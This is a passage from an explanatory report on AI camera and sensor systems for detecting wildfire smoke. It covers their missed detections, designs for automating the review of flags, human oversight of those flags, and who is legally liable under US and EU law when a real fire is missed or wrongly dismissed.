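The best-documented missed fires involve air sensors rather than cameras. The US Department of Homeland Security spent nearly $3 million on sensors from N5 Sensors, a Maryland company. The sensors use AI to recognize smoke particles and gases in the air. The department's inspector general found that they didn't detect fires consistently, according to *U.S. Federal Audit Finds AI Wildfire Sensors Failed to Reliably Detect Fires* (Kassis, 2026). In March 2025, four sensors within 1.5 miles (2.4 km) of a brush fire in Tennessee failed to detect it. In July 2023, a sensor missed a fire about 3.5 miles (5.6 km) away that a nearby camera system identified.

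The sensors failed mainly because of the wind, since they can't detect smoke that blows away from them. Cameras don't have that weakness, so the sensors' failures don't show how often cameras miss fires. The auditors' method is more relevant. They visited sites, interviewed the agencies that received the alerts, and compared the alerts with known fires and 911 calls. One agency had received 13 alerts in about a year. Nine were false, and three of the four real ones came after someone had called 911.

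The auditors couldn't fully analyze the sensors' performance, partly because N5 had no policy for keeping its data. A camera center that deletes dismissed flags after a week would create the same problem, since a fire may not enter the official records until later. Keeping a still image, the bearing, the score and the analyst's decision for each dismissal would take little storage. An auditor would also need the surrounding footage to judge faint smoke, so the center should keep that at least until it has checked the season's fire records.

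## Which parts of the review can be automated

Software already does much of the routine work around the review, but people still make most of the difficult judgments. A center that keeps its dismissed flags can replay them to see which ones software could safely have rejected.

| Task | What software does now | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering obvious false flags | Drops weak, brief and repeated detections | Reject the false flags that get through |
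| Comparing cameras | Crosses bearings and estimates a location | Decide whether two cameras show the same plume |
| Checking satellite data | Looks for hot spots and displays images | Decide what a missing hot spot means |
| Checking burn permits | Little that anyone has described publicly | Look up permits and call landowners |
| Judging doubtful smoke | Gives a score; researchers are testing newer models | Confirm, dismiss or keep watching |
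| Notifying | Assembles and sends the alert | Confirm the fire first, and call if nobody answers |

Notifying users is the step closest to being fully automated. Once a Pano analyst confirms a fire, the system automatically alerts all users, according to Carahsoft. Pano is also automating part of the next step, judging how dangerous the fire is. TMCnet (2026) reported that Pano's June 2026 release added software that predicts how a detected fire will behave.

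AI also helps sort satellite data. In *How AI is playing a growing role in wildfire response* (Falconer, 2026), Jason Fallon, who heads wildland fire intelligence at the US Wildland Fire Service, says it helps staff "separate noise from reality".

Burn permits should be easy for software to check, since it only has to compare a flag's place and time with a list of permits. The list leaves out burns that need no permit, but software could still attach any matching permit to the flag and let the analyst decide.

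Simple filters borrowed from another field need care because they can reject real smoke. The fire module in *A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Real-Time Intelligent Video Surveillance* requires a higher score for smoke (0.55) than for flames (0.40), because clouds, steam and gray surfaces resemble smoke. It also rejects any detection that covers less than 0.3% of the frame, which is 18,000 pixels in a mountaintop image of 3,000 by 2,000 pixels. *SmokeBench* sorted about 5,000 wildfire camera images by the area of the box around the smoke, and in the smallest two-fifths the box covered 11,232 pixels or fewer. In images of 3,000 by 2,000 pixels, the surveillance rule would reject all plumes of that size.

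### A second model that looks before the analyst

A second model can check each flagged image before a person does. Because it processes only flagged images, it can use more computing time on each than the first model, which has to scan every image quickly.

*veriFIRE* (2026) describes an airborne infrared system that already works this way. One neural network picks out suspicious regions. A second takes each region, together with an earlier, fire-free view of the same place, and scores the chance that the new image shows a real target. To train and test the second network, the developers added artificial fire signals to real recordings, which gives them as many examples as they want. However, real smoke seen from a mountaintop varies far more than a hot spot seen from the air.

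For smoke, the second model could be a vision-language model, which takes images and text and answers in words. It could use the red box, the earlier frames and a map of known stacks, then give a reason for its answer. Older models of this kind were poor at finding small plumes. In *SmokeBench*, OpenAI's GPT-4o recognized 93% of the largest plumes but 53% of the smallest, and none of the models tested could reliably mark where the smoke was.

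Newer models still often miss smoke from young fires. In the test by Zhao and colleagues, six models recognized 25% to 50% of the smoke in images from the first ten minutes, or 36% to 57% when also given an earlier image. They did better over time. Each of the 28 camera sequences included four smoke images, taken about 5, 15, 25 and 40 minutes after the smoke appeared. When given an earlier image as well, the models recognized smoke at least once in 21 to 26 sequences.

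These results probably understate what a purpose-built second model could do. The models received no worked examples and ran without extra reasoning, and the images had no red box to show where to look. But the clear images were ordinary ones, and images that a first model had already wrongly flagged would probably cause more false positives.

Suppose a second model accepts 75% of real flags and 5% of false ones. In the imaginary network, it would pass about 44 of the 730 daily flags to the analysts, and about one in six of those would be real. It would also reject two or three real fires a day when they are first flagged. If the center used the model only to sort the queue, analysts would open those 44 flags first and still see the rest. Sorting would provide most of the gain in speed without rejecting any real fires, but it would save no staff time.

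### Thresholds that guarantee a detection rate

Before letting software dismiss flags without human review, a center needs to know how many fires it would miss. It can't work this out from an ordinary confidence threshold. *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (November 2026) ran two small public detectors on the same images at a threshold of 0.5. One missed 17.3% of the images with fire or smoke, and the other missed 8.4%.

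The study's remedy is a method called split conformal prediction. The developer collects *n* images known to show fire or smoke, has the detector score them, and sorts the scores from lowest to highest. If α is the share of misses the developer will accept, the threshold is the score in position *k*, counting from the bottom:

*k* = α(*n* + 1), rounded down

With 999 images and a 5% limit, *k* is 50. The score of a new image of the same kind is equally likely to fall into any of the 1,000 gaps before, between and after the sorted scores. Only 50 of those gaps are below the threshold, so the chance of a miss is at most 5%. This holds even for a bad detector, but its threshold will be low and it will raise many false alarms.

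The study randomly split 4,306 images in half 200 times, setting the threshold on one half and testing it on the other. On average, both detectors kept their miss rates within limits of 10%, 5% and 1%. At the 5% limit, they raised false alarms on 1.2% to 3.0% of clear images, depending on the detector and the method of combining its detections into one score. At the 1% limit, the range was 6.7% to 21.9%.

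But the guarantee covers the average image, and some kinds of image are much easier than others. These are the detection rates with a 95% target:

| Image shows | YOLOv8n | YOLOv5s |
|---|---|---|
| Flames and smoke | 99.6% | 99.2% |
| Flames only | 95.4% | 98.1% |
| Smoke only | 91.8% | 91.4% |

Images with flames raised the average enough to hide the shortfall on smoke. If 200 fires first appeared as smoke alone, as young fires often do, a center relying on the 95% figure would expect to miss ten of them in their first image but would miss 16 or 17.

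A center could set a separate threshold for faint smoke, but with a 1% limit it would need at least 99 example images. With fewer, *k* stays below 1 and the method lets every flag through. The images should come from different fires, because successive frames of one plume are nearly identical. Haze and night images would each need their own set. As with planted test images, the examples should also include fires that analysts wrongly dismissed.

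Even then, no useful threshold can recover the worst misses in the study, which had a score of 0.00 because the detector had drawn no box. The guarantee also fails if new images differ from the old ones, for example after the center adds cameras in a different landscape.

The method still looks promising as a filter. At the 1% limit, the detectors correctly rejected between 78% and 93% of clear images. A second model that did as well on flagged images would remove most of the analysts' work, but would wrongly reject about one flagged fire in 100. It is unknown whether any model can do that on flagged images, since the study used single images from one general collection.

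### Drones that fly to the smoke

A drone can check an uncertain detection by flying to the site. In March 2025, the German company Dryad Networks demonstrated a drone that flies to where gas sensors on trees have detected a fire and sends back infrared images, according to ABC News' *An AI-based drone that speeds up the detection and monitoring of wildfires*. Caltech's *mITRAR* (2026) describes a similar demonstration in San Bernardino in May 2026. A sensor detected smoke a few feet away, a scout drone flew over to assess it, and software proposed several responses. A person then chose to send a larger drone carrying water.

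A competition in Alaska in June 2026 tested systems that worked without a human reviewer. To win, a team's system had to detect and suppress a dangerous fire in a 1,000-square-kilometer area within ten minutes, without disturbing any decoy fires, according to XPRIZE's *Fighting Fire with Innovation*. The decoys tested whether the system could verify a fire as well as respond quickly. Dryad's sensors detected a small fire within minutes and triggered a drone that found and attacked it, according to the company's account in ITWeb Africa. In a separate demonstration, Dryad's system detected and put out a fire in under 12 minutes with no human involved, chief executive Carsten Brinkschulte wrote in *Dryad Demonstrates Wildfire Detection and Suppression System*.

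These trials come closer to alerts without human review than anything else companies have described in any detail. In all of them, the first detection came from a sensor close to the fire. A distant camera may provide only a bearing to the smoke, so the drone might have to search for it.

Distance also limits how quickly a drone can help. *Rapid drone-based wildfire detection at a fraction of current prevention spending* (2026), a modeling study, found that about half of 817 Californian fires in 2024 started within 10 km of an ALERTCalifornia camera, and 93% within 32 km. A drone kept at the camera and flying at 60 km/h would take up to ten minutes to reach the nearer fires and up to about half an hour to reach most of the others. An analyst usually decides sooner. Drones therefore make most sense for flags that an analyst would otherwise keep watching, and there are far too many false flags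 for drones to check them all. Drones may also be least available when they are most needed, as in January 2025, when high winds kept aircraft from tracking the Eaton Fire.

Federal agencies already fly drones over wildfires, but *Drones Are Already on the Front Lines of Wildfire Response* (Hossain, 2026) describes drones mapping fires, finding hot spots and lighting planned burns rather than checking AI smoke detections.

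### Whether to keep a person in the chain

Vendors and officials who want to keep human review usually cite false alarms first, as Pano's Sonia Kastner does. In a broader argument, Fallon told Falconer that AI doesn't have "30 years of experience fighting fire" and might not know that the people at the end of a road have no cars and will need help to evacuate.

That is a good reason to have a person decide how to respond to a fire, but a weaker reason to have one decide whether a gray smudge is fog, which depends more on the picture than on the residents. The review *State-of-the-art electronic systems and decision-making architectures for wildfire detection and suppression* (Baydemir, 2026) divides the work similarly, with machines handling perception and reporting exceptions while operators keep the power to approve and override. Under that division, software could take over much of flag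 review, and people would still control the dispatch. Context does matter in review when the smoke is real but harmless, as with a planned burn missing from the permit list.

People who want to remove human review argue that it can add a minute or two, that staffing it around the clock is expensive, and that analysts make mistakes. Brinkschulte argues that fire suppression has to become "ultra-early and autonomous". He sells an autonomous system and Pano sells a service that includes human review, so both have a commercial interest in the question.

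Human error is the most serious of these objections, because dismissing a real fire can delay dispatch far longer than a review does. But it justifies removing the analyst only if the agency can handle the false alarms the analyst now stops. In the earlier dispatch example, sending engines before review made sense when a flag had more than about a 9% chance of being a fire. For the imaginary network's average flag to reach 9%, the software would have to cut its false flags from 720 a day to about 100. A flag for a thick column of smoke may already exceed 9%, so the agency doesn't have to treat every flag the same way.

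### Three ways to arrange the review

A center can review flags before sending alerts, as Pano does. It can send alerts and review them at the same time, much as CAL FIRE starts sending resources as a detection comes in. Or it can have software handle the clear cases and give analysts only the doubtful ones.

The table compares these designs over 30 days in the imaginary network, using invented rates. There are 300 real flags and 21,600 false ones, and analysts spend 45 seconds on each flag they review. When they review every flag, they wrongly dismiss 15 fires and wrongly confirm 216 false flags. In the last design, a second model handles some flags without human review. It sends out 140 as alerts, 120 of them real, and dismisses 16,206, six of them real. Analysts review the rest and wrongly dismiss 12 fires.

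| | Review before alert | Alert and review together | Review doubtful flags only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fires reported to the agency | 285 | 300 | 282 |
| False reports to the agency | 216 | 21,600 | 216 |
| Reported fires that wait for review | 285 | 0 | 162 |
| Analyst hours | 274 | 274 | 69 |

If the agency receives each flag while analysts are still reviewing it, it learns of every flagged fire immediately but also gets 720 false reports a day. Analysts would withdraw nearly all of these within minutes, but each withdrawal would have to reach everyone who had seen the original alert. Dispatchers would soon stop reading the alerts or start reviewing them themselves. This design works better inside a command center, where the reviewer and dispatcher can talk, or for the few flags that are almost certainly smoke.

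Reviewing only doubtful flags cuts the analysts' hours by three-quarters but misses three more fires than reviewing everything. It could miss fewer fires than the table shows, because analysts would see a real fire in about one flag in 32 instead of one in 73, which should weaken the low-prevalence effect. It could also save less time if each doubtful flag took longer than 45 seconds to review.

Dismissing flags automatically saves about 203 hours of review in the month, while the 140 automatic alerts save less than two. But automatic dismissals are also riskier. A crew that finds no fire will report the mistake, whereas if software dismisses a real fire, the mistake may go unnoticed until someone calls 911.

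A center could therefore start by sending alerts for near-certain smoke immediately, while analysts still review every flag. In the example, the center would report 285 fires, 120 of them without waiting for review. It could also record which flags the software would have dismissed and check them against the season's fire records before letting the software dismiss any on its own.

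## Who is responsible for a missed or wrongly dismissed fire

If software dismisses a real fire on its own, no analyst can be blamed, but people who lose their homes will still want to know who has to pay. No lawsuit over a failure of wildfire camera detection or review appears to have become public, so the answer has to come from settled rules and from cases about fire departments, alarm companies and evacuation warnings.

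Suppose a vendor watches a California canyon for both the local fire agency and the electric utility. At 2 p.m. on a windy day, the software flags faint smoke. An analyst studies it for 40 seconds, takes it for dust and dismisses it. Somebody calls 911 at 2:40 p.m. By evening, 12 homes worth $12 million have burned. The center's log shows the flag and the dismissal.

To win a negligence case, the homeowners would have to prove that a defendant owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and so caused their loss. If other experienced analysts also see dust in the same frames, the analyst who dismissed the flag probably acted reasonably, even though the dismissal was wrong. The homeowners would have a better case if the analyst had dismissed the flag in two seconds, or if the software had flagged the same spot three times. They could also argue that the center was careless, for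 instance because it left one person to handle 180 flags an hour.

Causation may be harder to prove. Suppose each home had a 90% chance of burning with the response that came, and would have had a 60% chance with an alert at 2:01 p.m. The earlier alert would then have saved 30 of every 90 homes that burned, or one-third. Courts generally require proof that the delay more likely than not caused the loss, so each homeowner would probably lose. If the earlier alert would have cut the risk to 30%, it would have saved two-thirds of the burned homes, and the owners could win on this point.

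### The fire agency

Under the public duty doctrine, a government owes its duty of protection to the public as a whole, not to any particular person, so someone the fire department failed to protect usually can't sue. The main exception is a special relationship between the government and that person, typically one in which an official promised help and the person relied on the promise. Courts in Arizona and Colorado have abandoned the doctrine, although statutes there give governments some immunity.

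In California, a public body is liable for an injury only if a statute makes it liable, and a statutory immunity normally overrides that liability. Sections 850 and 850.2 of the California Legislature's *2009 California Government Code* (2009) protect public entities and their employees from liability for failing "to provide fire protection service" or enough staff, equipment or facilities. The California Legislature's *Government Code section 850.4* (1963) adds immunity for the condition of firefighting equipment and for "any injury caused in fighting fires", with an exception for some motor vehicle accidents.

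The drafters' reasoning was that elected governments, not judges and juries, should decide how much fire protection to provide. Bonta, Harbourt and colleagues (2026), in *Petition for Writ of Mandate and/or Prohibition*, quote this reasoning on behalf of the state, which is defending itself against claims over the 2025 Palisades Fire. They naturally chose the cases that help the state, but courts have applied the immunity to some serious failures:

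| Case | Alleged failure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Heieck and Moran v. Modesto (1966) | A closed valve left hydrants dry, and the city didn't call the county's tank trucks | City not liable |
| Vedder v. Imperial (1974) | An airport stored gasoline with no means of controlling a gasoline fire | Immunity didn't apply |
| San Francisco v. Superior Court (1984) | A man ran to a firehouse for help, but the crew was at a dinner elsewhere | City immune |
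| Cochran v. Herzog Engraving (1984) | A city didn't properly inspect a factory that handled combustible materials | City immune |
| Cairns v. Los Angeles (1997) | A closed road kept firefighters from reaching a fire | City and county immune |
| Grijalva v. Superior Court (2008) | Crews left a fire 90% contained and it escaped | No duty to those who lost property |

The San Francisco case is the closest to a situation where a verification center receives a flag and nobody responds. If a fire agency's own analyst had dismissed the smoke in the canyon, the agency would very probably be immune, though this is an inference because no court seems to have applied these sections to an AI detection. The agency's position is even stronger if a vendor dismissed the flag, because the agency never heard about the fire. Homeowners might argue that the agency chose a bad vendor, but choosing a vendor looks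 like a decision about how much fire protection to provide.

A promise could affect liability. In *Heieck and Moran v. City of Modesto* (1966), the California Supreme Court rejected a claim by the owner of burned property that the fire department should have called the county for help, partly because nobody had promised to make that call. Suppose a resident phones to ask about smoke, and a dispatcher replies that the cameras show only dust and there is no need to leave. If the resident stays and is hurt, a lawyer could argue that the reply created a special relationship. It is uncertain whether that argument would overcome section 850.

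The immunity is also less secure when the danger is on the government's own land. Homeowners in the Palisades Fire allege that embers from a fire on January 1, 2025 smoldered in Topanga State Park for six days and then rekindled in high winds. They say the state should have posted a fire watch or used a thermal camera, which is close to a claim of failed monitoring. In the Los Angeles County Superior Court's *Order re Defendant State of California’s Demurrer to the Master Complaint* (2026), Judge Samantha Jessner refused to dismiss the claim without more facts, including how agencies normally watch embers after a fire.

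The Los Angeles County Superior Court's *Minute Order* (2026) records that Jessner signed and filed the order on February 19, although its heading still labels it tentative. An appeals court declined to intervene, according to the California Courts Newsroom's *Appeals court lets Palisades Fire claims against city, state proceed* (2026). Neither court has found the state liable. If the claim succeeds, an agency that ignored smoke on its own burned land could face greater liability than one that ignored smoke on a private ranch.

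Claims Journal (2026) reported that Jessner also let property owners sue the city's water utility over the supply of water for firefighting. California allows a claim called inverse condemnation, under which a public body can owe compensation if a public improvement damages property while working as designed, even if the body wasn't careless. Homeowners could try the same claim against a publicly owned camera network, but it would be unlikely to succeed because a camera neither starts nor feeds a fire, and an analyst's single mistake isn't part of the design.

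A court has treated late warnings differently from water supply. In litigation over the Eaton Fire, which burned at the same time, the utility Southern California Edison tried to shift some of the blame to Los Angeles County. Edison said the first evacuation notices reached western Altadena more than nine hours after the fire began. Judge Laura Seigle held that the county was immune from that claim but could face one about overgrown brush, according to Insurance Journal's *Edison Gets Mixed Rulings on Bid to Spread Blame for LA Wildfire* (2026). She also dismissed claims about the county's firefighting decisions, as Daily Journal's *Edison's Eaton Fire vegetation claims against county may proceed* (2026) reports. A claim over a slow response to a camera alert looks more like the dismissed claims than the one about brush.

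Courts have not settled whether an immune agency's mistakes can still reduce what others owe it. *A conference with a bunch of denials and not much else* (Ettinger, 2026) describes a case in which CAL FIRE is seeking hundreds of millions of dollars from PG&E. The parties disagree over whether the immunity prevents only lawsuits against the agency or also any finding that it was at fault. In April 2026, the state supreme court sent the dispute back to an appeals court to decide. Suppose CAL FIRE spent $100 million on a fire, and a fifth of that cost resulted from the agency wrongly dismissing a smoke detection. The utility might owe $80 million if the immunity covers only lawsuits, but it would owe the full amount if the immunity also covers fault.

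### The vendor's contract

The fire agency's immunity doesn't automatically cover a private vendor. Sections 850 to 850.4 of the Government Code protect public entities and public employees, and the code's definition of an employee excludes independent contractors. The same 40-second dismissal could therefore leave a CAL FIRE analyst immune but expose a vendor to a lawsuit. No court seems to have ruled on this question for smoke review.

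The vendor's main protection against claims by its own customers is the contract. Pano AI advertises that human review helps "validate AI performance and ensure alert relevancy", but this doesn't guarantee that its analysts will recognize every fire. Public contracts showing how camera vendors limit their liability are hard to find. The *Terms of Service* for Watch Duty, an app that sends wildfire alerts to the public, include warranty disclaimers, limits on liability and an indemnity, which is a promise to cover another party's losses. A camera vendor would probably want similar terms, though a large utility has far more power to negotiate than an app user.

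Alarm contracts show how low the limits can be. One contract quoted by New York courts limited Wells Fargo Alarm's liability to the annual charge or $10,000, whichever was less. Suppose the utility in the canyon pays $2 million a year for 40 cameras and lost $3 million in equipment. A limit equal to the annual charge would leave it $1 million short, and under the Wells Fargo wording it could recover only $10,000.

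Courts usually enforce contractual limits on an alarm company's liability when the company was merely careless. In 1953, the California Supreme Court upheld a $50 limit in a burglar alarm contract after a food market lost tens of thousands of dollars. The New York Court of Appeals has said that companies can generally use a contract to exclude liability for negligence or cap it at a nominal sum. New York doesn't allow this for gross negligence, meaning conduct that shows reckless indifference to other people's rights or comes close to intentional wrongdoing. In a 2007 case about a summer camp, the California Supreme Court held that a release from liability for future gross negligence is generally unenforceable.

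The New York Court of Appeals' *Sommer v. Federal Signal Corp* (1992) describes an alarm-monitoring failure that resembles a wrong dismissal. Holmes Protection monitored the fire alarm in a 42-story Manhattan skyscraper. One morning in April 1985, the building's chief engineer phoned to ask Holmes to switch the service back on, not knowing that Holmes had already done so. The dispatcher, allegedly an untrained substitute, mistakenly concluded that the engineer wanted the service off. When fire signals began to arrive seven to nine minutes later, the dispatcher ignored them. Other people reported the fire several minutes after that.

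The building's owner sought more than $7 million. Holmes's contract excluded liability for negligence, and a second clause limited any payment to $250 or 10% of the annual charge, whichever was less. The court held that neither clause would protect Holmes if it had been grossly negligent, and left the question of whether it had been for trial.

In another New York case, from the 1990s, an alarm company's employee twice failed to respond to a signal of a possible burglary, despite hourly audible reminders. An appeals court called this ordinary negligence and enforced the limit. It is hard to predict where courts will draw the line between the two cases, but the analyst in the canyon looked at the smoke and misjudged it, which is less serious than the conduct in either case. An analyst who cleared 50 flags at once without opening them would be much closer to gross negligence, as would a manager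 who knew about it and let it continue.

The customer's insurer may be unable to recover its payout from the vendor, even if the vendor was grossly negligent. After paying a claim, an insurer normally takes over the customer's right to sue whoever caused the loss. But New York courts have enforced contracts in which an alarm company's customer gave up that right in advance, even where the insurer alleged gross negligence. Such a clause wouldn't ordinarily bind the insurers of the 12 homes, because neither they nor the homeowners signed the vendor's contract.

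### Homeowners who never signed the contract

Homeowners outside the contract face a different problem, which is to show that the vendor owed them any duty at all. American courts often turn to section 324A of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of the law by the American Law Institute. It covers someone who agrees to provide a service to one party and should recognize that the service is necessary to protect others. If that person is careless and someone else suffers physical harm, liability depends on meeting at least one of three conditions:

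- the carelessness increased the risk of harm
- the person had taken over a duty that the customer owed to the injured party
- the harm happened because the customer or the injured party relied on the service

California courts follow this section. Applying it to smoke review is an inference, and much depends on what fire detection the canyon had before the vendor arrived.

If the fire agency previously had no cameras, the vendor could argue that its mistake left the homeowners no worse off, because the 911 call would have come at 2:40 p.m. anyway. The California Supreme Court used similar reasoning in a 2000 case about a delayed traffic signal, holding that failing to remove an existing danger doesn't increase the risk. But if the agency used to receive the software's flags directly, it might have sent an engine at 2:02 p.m. without the vendor's review. The homeowners could then argue that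 the review made them less safe.

The argument that a vendor took over its customer's duty is weak when the customer is a California fire agency, because the Grijalva court held that such agencies owe no duty to people who lose property in a fire. The argument is stronger when the customer is a utility, which must operate its power lines with care. A vendor hired specifically to watch those lines may have taken over part of that duty.

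The homeowners' best argument might be that the agency relied on the vendor. If the agency closed a lookout tower or stopped watching its own feeds because the vendor had promised round-the-clock review, it gave up a check that might have caught the fire. The homeowners themselves needn't have known about the cameras. They would still have to show that the old check would probably have worked, which could be difficult because a lookout might also have mistaken the smoke for dust.

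Older cases about water companies favor the vendor. The Heieck opinion cites California decisions from 1904 and 1911 in which neither a city nor a property owner could recover fire losses from a private company that had failed to maintain its water system. Judges have long worried that a company with a modest public contract could otherwise become liable for a whole town's fire losses. A vendor that charges $50,000 per camera would make the same argument about a $12 million loss.

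The closest current lawsuit concerns evacuation warnings. The family of Stacey Darden, who died in the Eaton Fire, has sued Genasys, which Los Angeles County hired to provide the warnings, according to LAist's *Lawsuit claims company behind Eaton Fire evacuation warnings was negligent*. The family says the warnings came too late. Insurance Journal (2025) described what appears to be the same suit, brought by the sister of a woman killed in the fire, which also names Edison.

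If the case produces a ruling on whether Genasys owed residents a duty, it would be relevant to camera vendors, which are also private companies doing safety work for governments that have their own immunity. The comparison isn't exact, because an evacuation warning goes to residents, who may wait for it before leaving, while a smoke alert goes to a dispatcher.

People have also sued over false alarms, as the four students did after the false gun alert in Baltimore County. A false smoke alert is less likely than a false gun alert to hurt anyone directly, though a fire engine can crash while responding to fog mistaken for smoke.

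### The utility

Homeowners would probably seek compensation from the utility before the vendor. Dickie (2026) reports in *How wildfire litigation became big business in America* that lawsuits against utilities have become a fallback way of covering rising wildfire losses. If a power line started the canyon fire, the homeowners might not need to prove anything about cameras, because California law can make a utility pay for a fire its equipment caused even if the utility was careful.

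Applying that rule still requires evidence. In August 2026, Seigle tentatively refused to hold Edison liable for the Eaton Fire without a trial, according to Insurance Journal's *Edison Judge Balks at Holding Utility Liable for LA Wildfire* (2026). Days earlier, a county fire department report had attributed the fire to electrical arcing.

The cameras matter much more if a camper started the fire. Under a settled general rule, people who didn't create a danger have no duty to rescue others from it, even if they can see it. A utility therefore probably doesn't have to report smoke just because its camera shows it. But if the utility regularly alerts the fire agency, the agency may come to depend on those alerts, and the homeowners could then use the reliance argument against the utility as well as the vendor.

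A regulator's requirements could also create liability. Under section 2106 of California's Public Utilities Code, a utility is liable for failing to do something the law requires, as Downey Brand's *Supreme Court of California Rejects Class Action Suit Against PG&E* explains. If a binding wildfire plan required the utility to monitor its cameras at all hours, leaving the desk unstaffed might count as such a failure, though this is untested. Section 1759 of the code limits lawsuits that would interfere with the state utility commission's decisions. In *Gantner v. PG&E Corporation*, the California Supreme Court held that this limit barred a $2.5 billion claim over PG&E's 2019 power shutoffs. It might also block a homeowner's claim that the utility should have cut the power when smoke appeared.

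Camera footage could most hurt a utility whose line started the fire. If analysts at its watch desk saw smoke beneath a live line and left the power on, homeowners could use the recording to show that the utility knew of the danger. A jury might then award punitive damages on top of compensation.

Having no cameras also carries a legal risk, though some managers may conclude that it is safer not to look. In 1932, a federal appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for lost barges because their tugs had no working radios to receive storm warnings, even though few tugs carried them. As cameras become common, homeowners could similarly argue that a careful utility would have installed some. Moye (2026) reports in *Using AI to Detect Wildfires Faster* that PacifiCorp, which faces a class action over four Oregon fires in 2020, has since invested in advanced cameras.

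### The analyst

Homeowners could sue an analyst who carelessly dismissed the smoke, but in practice they would sue the employer, which has more money and is responsible for negligence that employees commit in the course of their work. This rule is settled law, and California applies it to fires. In 2021, the state supreme court ruled that a religious retreat could be liable for an employee's negligence in starting the Sherpa Fire, for which CAL FIRE is seeking $12.2 million in firefighting costs, according to Claims Journal's *Calif. Supreme Court Affirms Strict Liability Standard For Wildfire Suppression Costs* (2021).

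That ruling concerned a statute about people who start fires or let them escape, so it wouldn't let CAL FIRE recover costs from an analyst's employer just because the analyst missed a fire. The ordinary rule on employer liability would still apply to the homeowners' negligence claim. California also requires employers to cover losses that employees suffer as a direct result of doing their jobs, so the analyst would rarely have to pay in the end.

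Under section 815.2, which the Heieck court quotes, a public body is generally responsible for its employees' negligence unless the employee is immune. So if section 850 protects a CAL FIRE analyst, it also protects the agency. When a center covers a neighboring agency's territory, the California Legislature's *Government Code section 850.6* places any liability that a statute does impose on the agency that provided the service, not on the one that received it.

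Responsibility is harder to assign when the analyst works for a contractor, because companies aren't usually responsible for an independent contractor's negligence. If an overseas contractor employed the analyst in the canyon case, the vendor might say that the homeowners should sue the contractor. The homeowners could reply that the vendor was in charge because it wrote the procedures, trained the analysts and controlled the queue. They could also say that the vendor had promised the review and couldn't escape that promise by hiring someone else. Both replies have support in general tort law, but the result would depend on the contracts and on who actually ran the work.

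### What European law would add

The European Union's AI Act imposes extra obligations on the "high-risk" systems listed in its Annex III. Point 5(d) covers AI that evaluates emergency calls from people, or that is meant "to dispatch, or to establish priority in the dispatching of" emergency services, including firefighters. A camera flag isn't a call from a person, so whether the point covers smoke detection depends on whether the system is meant to dispatch firefighters or set their priority after the flag.

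| Arrangement | Probably high-risk under point 5(d)? |
|---|---|
| Software flags smoke, and a separate desk reviews it before telling dispatchers | Probably not |
| Software ranks suspected fires in a dispatcher's queue | Arguably yes |
| Software sends crews or drones without human review | Very probably yes |
| Software dismisses flags that nobody then sees | Unclear, since it decides that no crew will go |

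These are inferences from the text, and no court appears to have ruled on the point. In Brandenburg, foresters evaluate the smoke before a control center sends crews, so the detection software probably isn't high-risk. The argument for calling it high-risk would be much stronger if suspected fires reached the dispatch software before a forester had looked at them.

Article 6 also exempts a system on the Annex III list from the high-risk rules if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it only performs a preparatory task for a human assessment. Flagging smoke for an analyst fits that description quite well. But the analyst never sees a fire that the software doesn't flag, so the software has already made part of the decision. A provider that relies on the exemption has to document its reasons.

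If the system is high-risk, Article 14 requires the provider to design it so that people can oversee it effectively, which includes understanding its limits, overriding its output and stopping it. The provider must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. The analyst in the canyon made the opposite mistake by rejecting a correct flag. Article 14 doesn't name distrust after many false alarms, though an analyst who properly understood the system's limits would know about it. It requires two people to confirm a result only for certain biometric identification systems, so it wouldn't require a center to have a second analyst confirm smoke.

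Article 26 requires the organization that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A center that lets analysts dismiss flags but doesn't let them keep watching doubtful ones might have trouble showing that the analysts have enough authority.

These obligations were due to start on August 2, 2026, but amendments adopted this year postponed them to December 2, 2027 for systems on the Annex III list. Systems already in use by public authorities on that date generally have until August 2, 2030 to comply, so Brandenburg may have several years even if its system turns out to be high-risk.

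The new Product Liability Directive, unlike the AI Act, gives homeowners a right to compensation. It covers products that go on the market from December 9, 2026, and makes manufacturers liable for defective ones without proof of carelessness. It expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. Manufacturers can't exclude or cap this liability by contract, so limits like those in the American alarm contracts would have no effect on a homeowner's claim. Only individuals can claim, and not for property they use exclusively for work, so a family could seek compensation for a burned house but a timber company couldn't for its trees.

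The directive would help most with a missed fire. When a court judges whether a product meant to prevent damage is defective, it must consider whether the product failed to do so. A household smoke alarm that stays silent in a fire is the obvious example, and software that never flags a visible column of smoke is similar. One missed fire might not prove a defect, because nobody can reasonably expect software to recognize every faint plume 40 km away. The homeowner would also have to prove that the defect caused the loss. But if the technology makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume a defect or a causal link that appears likely.

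The directive applies less clearly to a wrongly dismissed fire. In the canyon, the software worked and a person made the mistake. The directive covers products and the digital services built into them, but not ordinary services, which probably include human review. The homeowners would have a stronger claim if they found a product fault that contributed to the dismissal, such as a display that hid earlier frames or software that suppressed repeat flags. The manufacturer would then have to compensate them in full, even though an analyst also made a mistake.

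They could otherwise sue for negligence under national law. In Brandenburg, the operators work for the state, and German law makes the state responsible when officials carelessly breach a duty owed to a particular person. A court would have to decide whether the duty to evaluate smoke protects individual homeowners or only the public in general. The American public duty doctrine raises much the same question, but German law has no blanket immunity for fire protection like California's. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make negligence claims involving AI easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

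### Whether blame falls on the nearest person

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that people tend to blame the human closest to an automated system's failure, even when that person had little control over it. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In her account, the operator absorbs the blame for the failure, which protects the technology and its makers.

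One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Early accounts stressed the operators' mistakes. The operators did misread the situation, but the control room's designers had made that mistake much more likely. A light in the control room misled the operators because it showed only that a valve had received the signal to close, not that it had closed.

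The analyst in the canyon is in a similar position. Other people set the software's threshold, which determined how many false flags came before the real one. They also decided how many people would be on duty and whether the analyst could leave a doubtful flag open. But the dismissal is recorded under the analyst's name, and a vendor that advertises human review of every detection can explain a missed fire as human error.

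The law of employers' liability answers only part of this objection. It moves the cost of the damage to the company, so the analyst is unlikely to have to pay for a house that burned down. But the company can still fire the analyst and leave the threshold and the staffing as they were. Contract workers abroad may be the easiest to replace.

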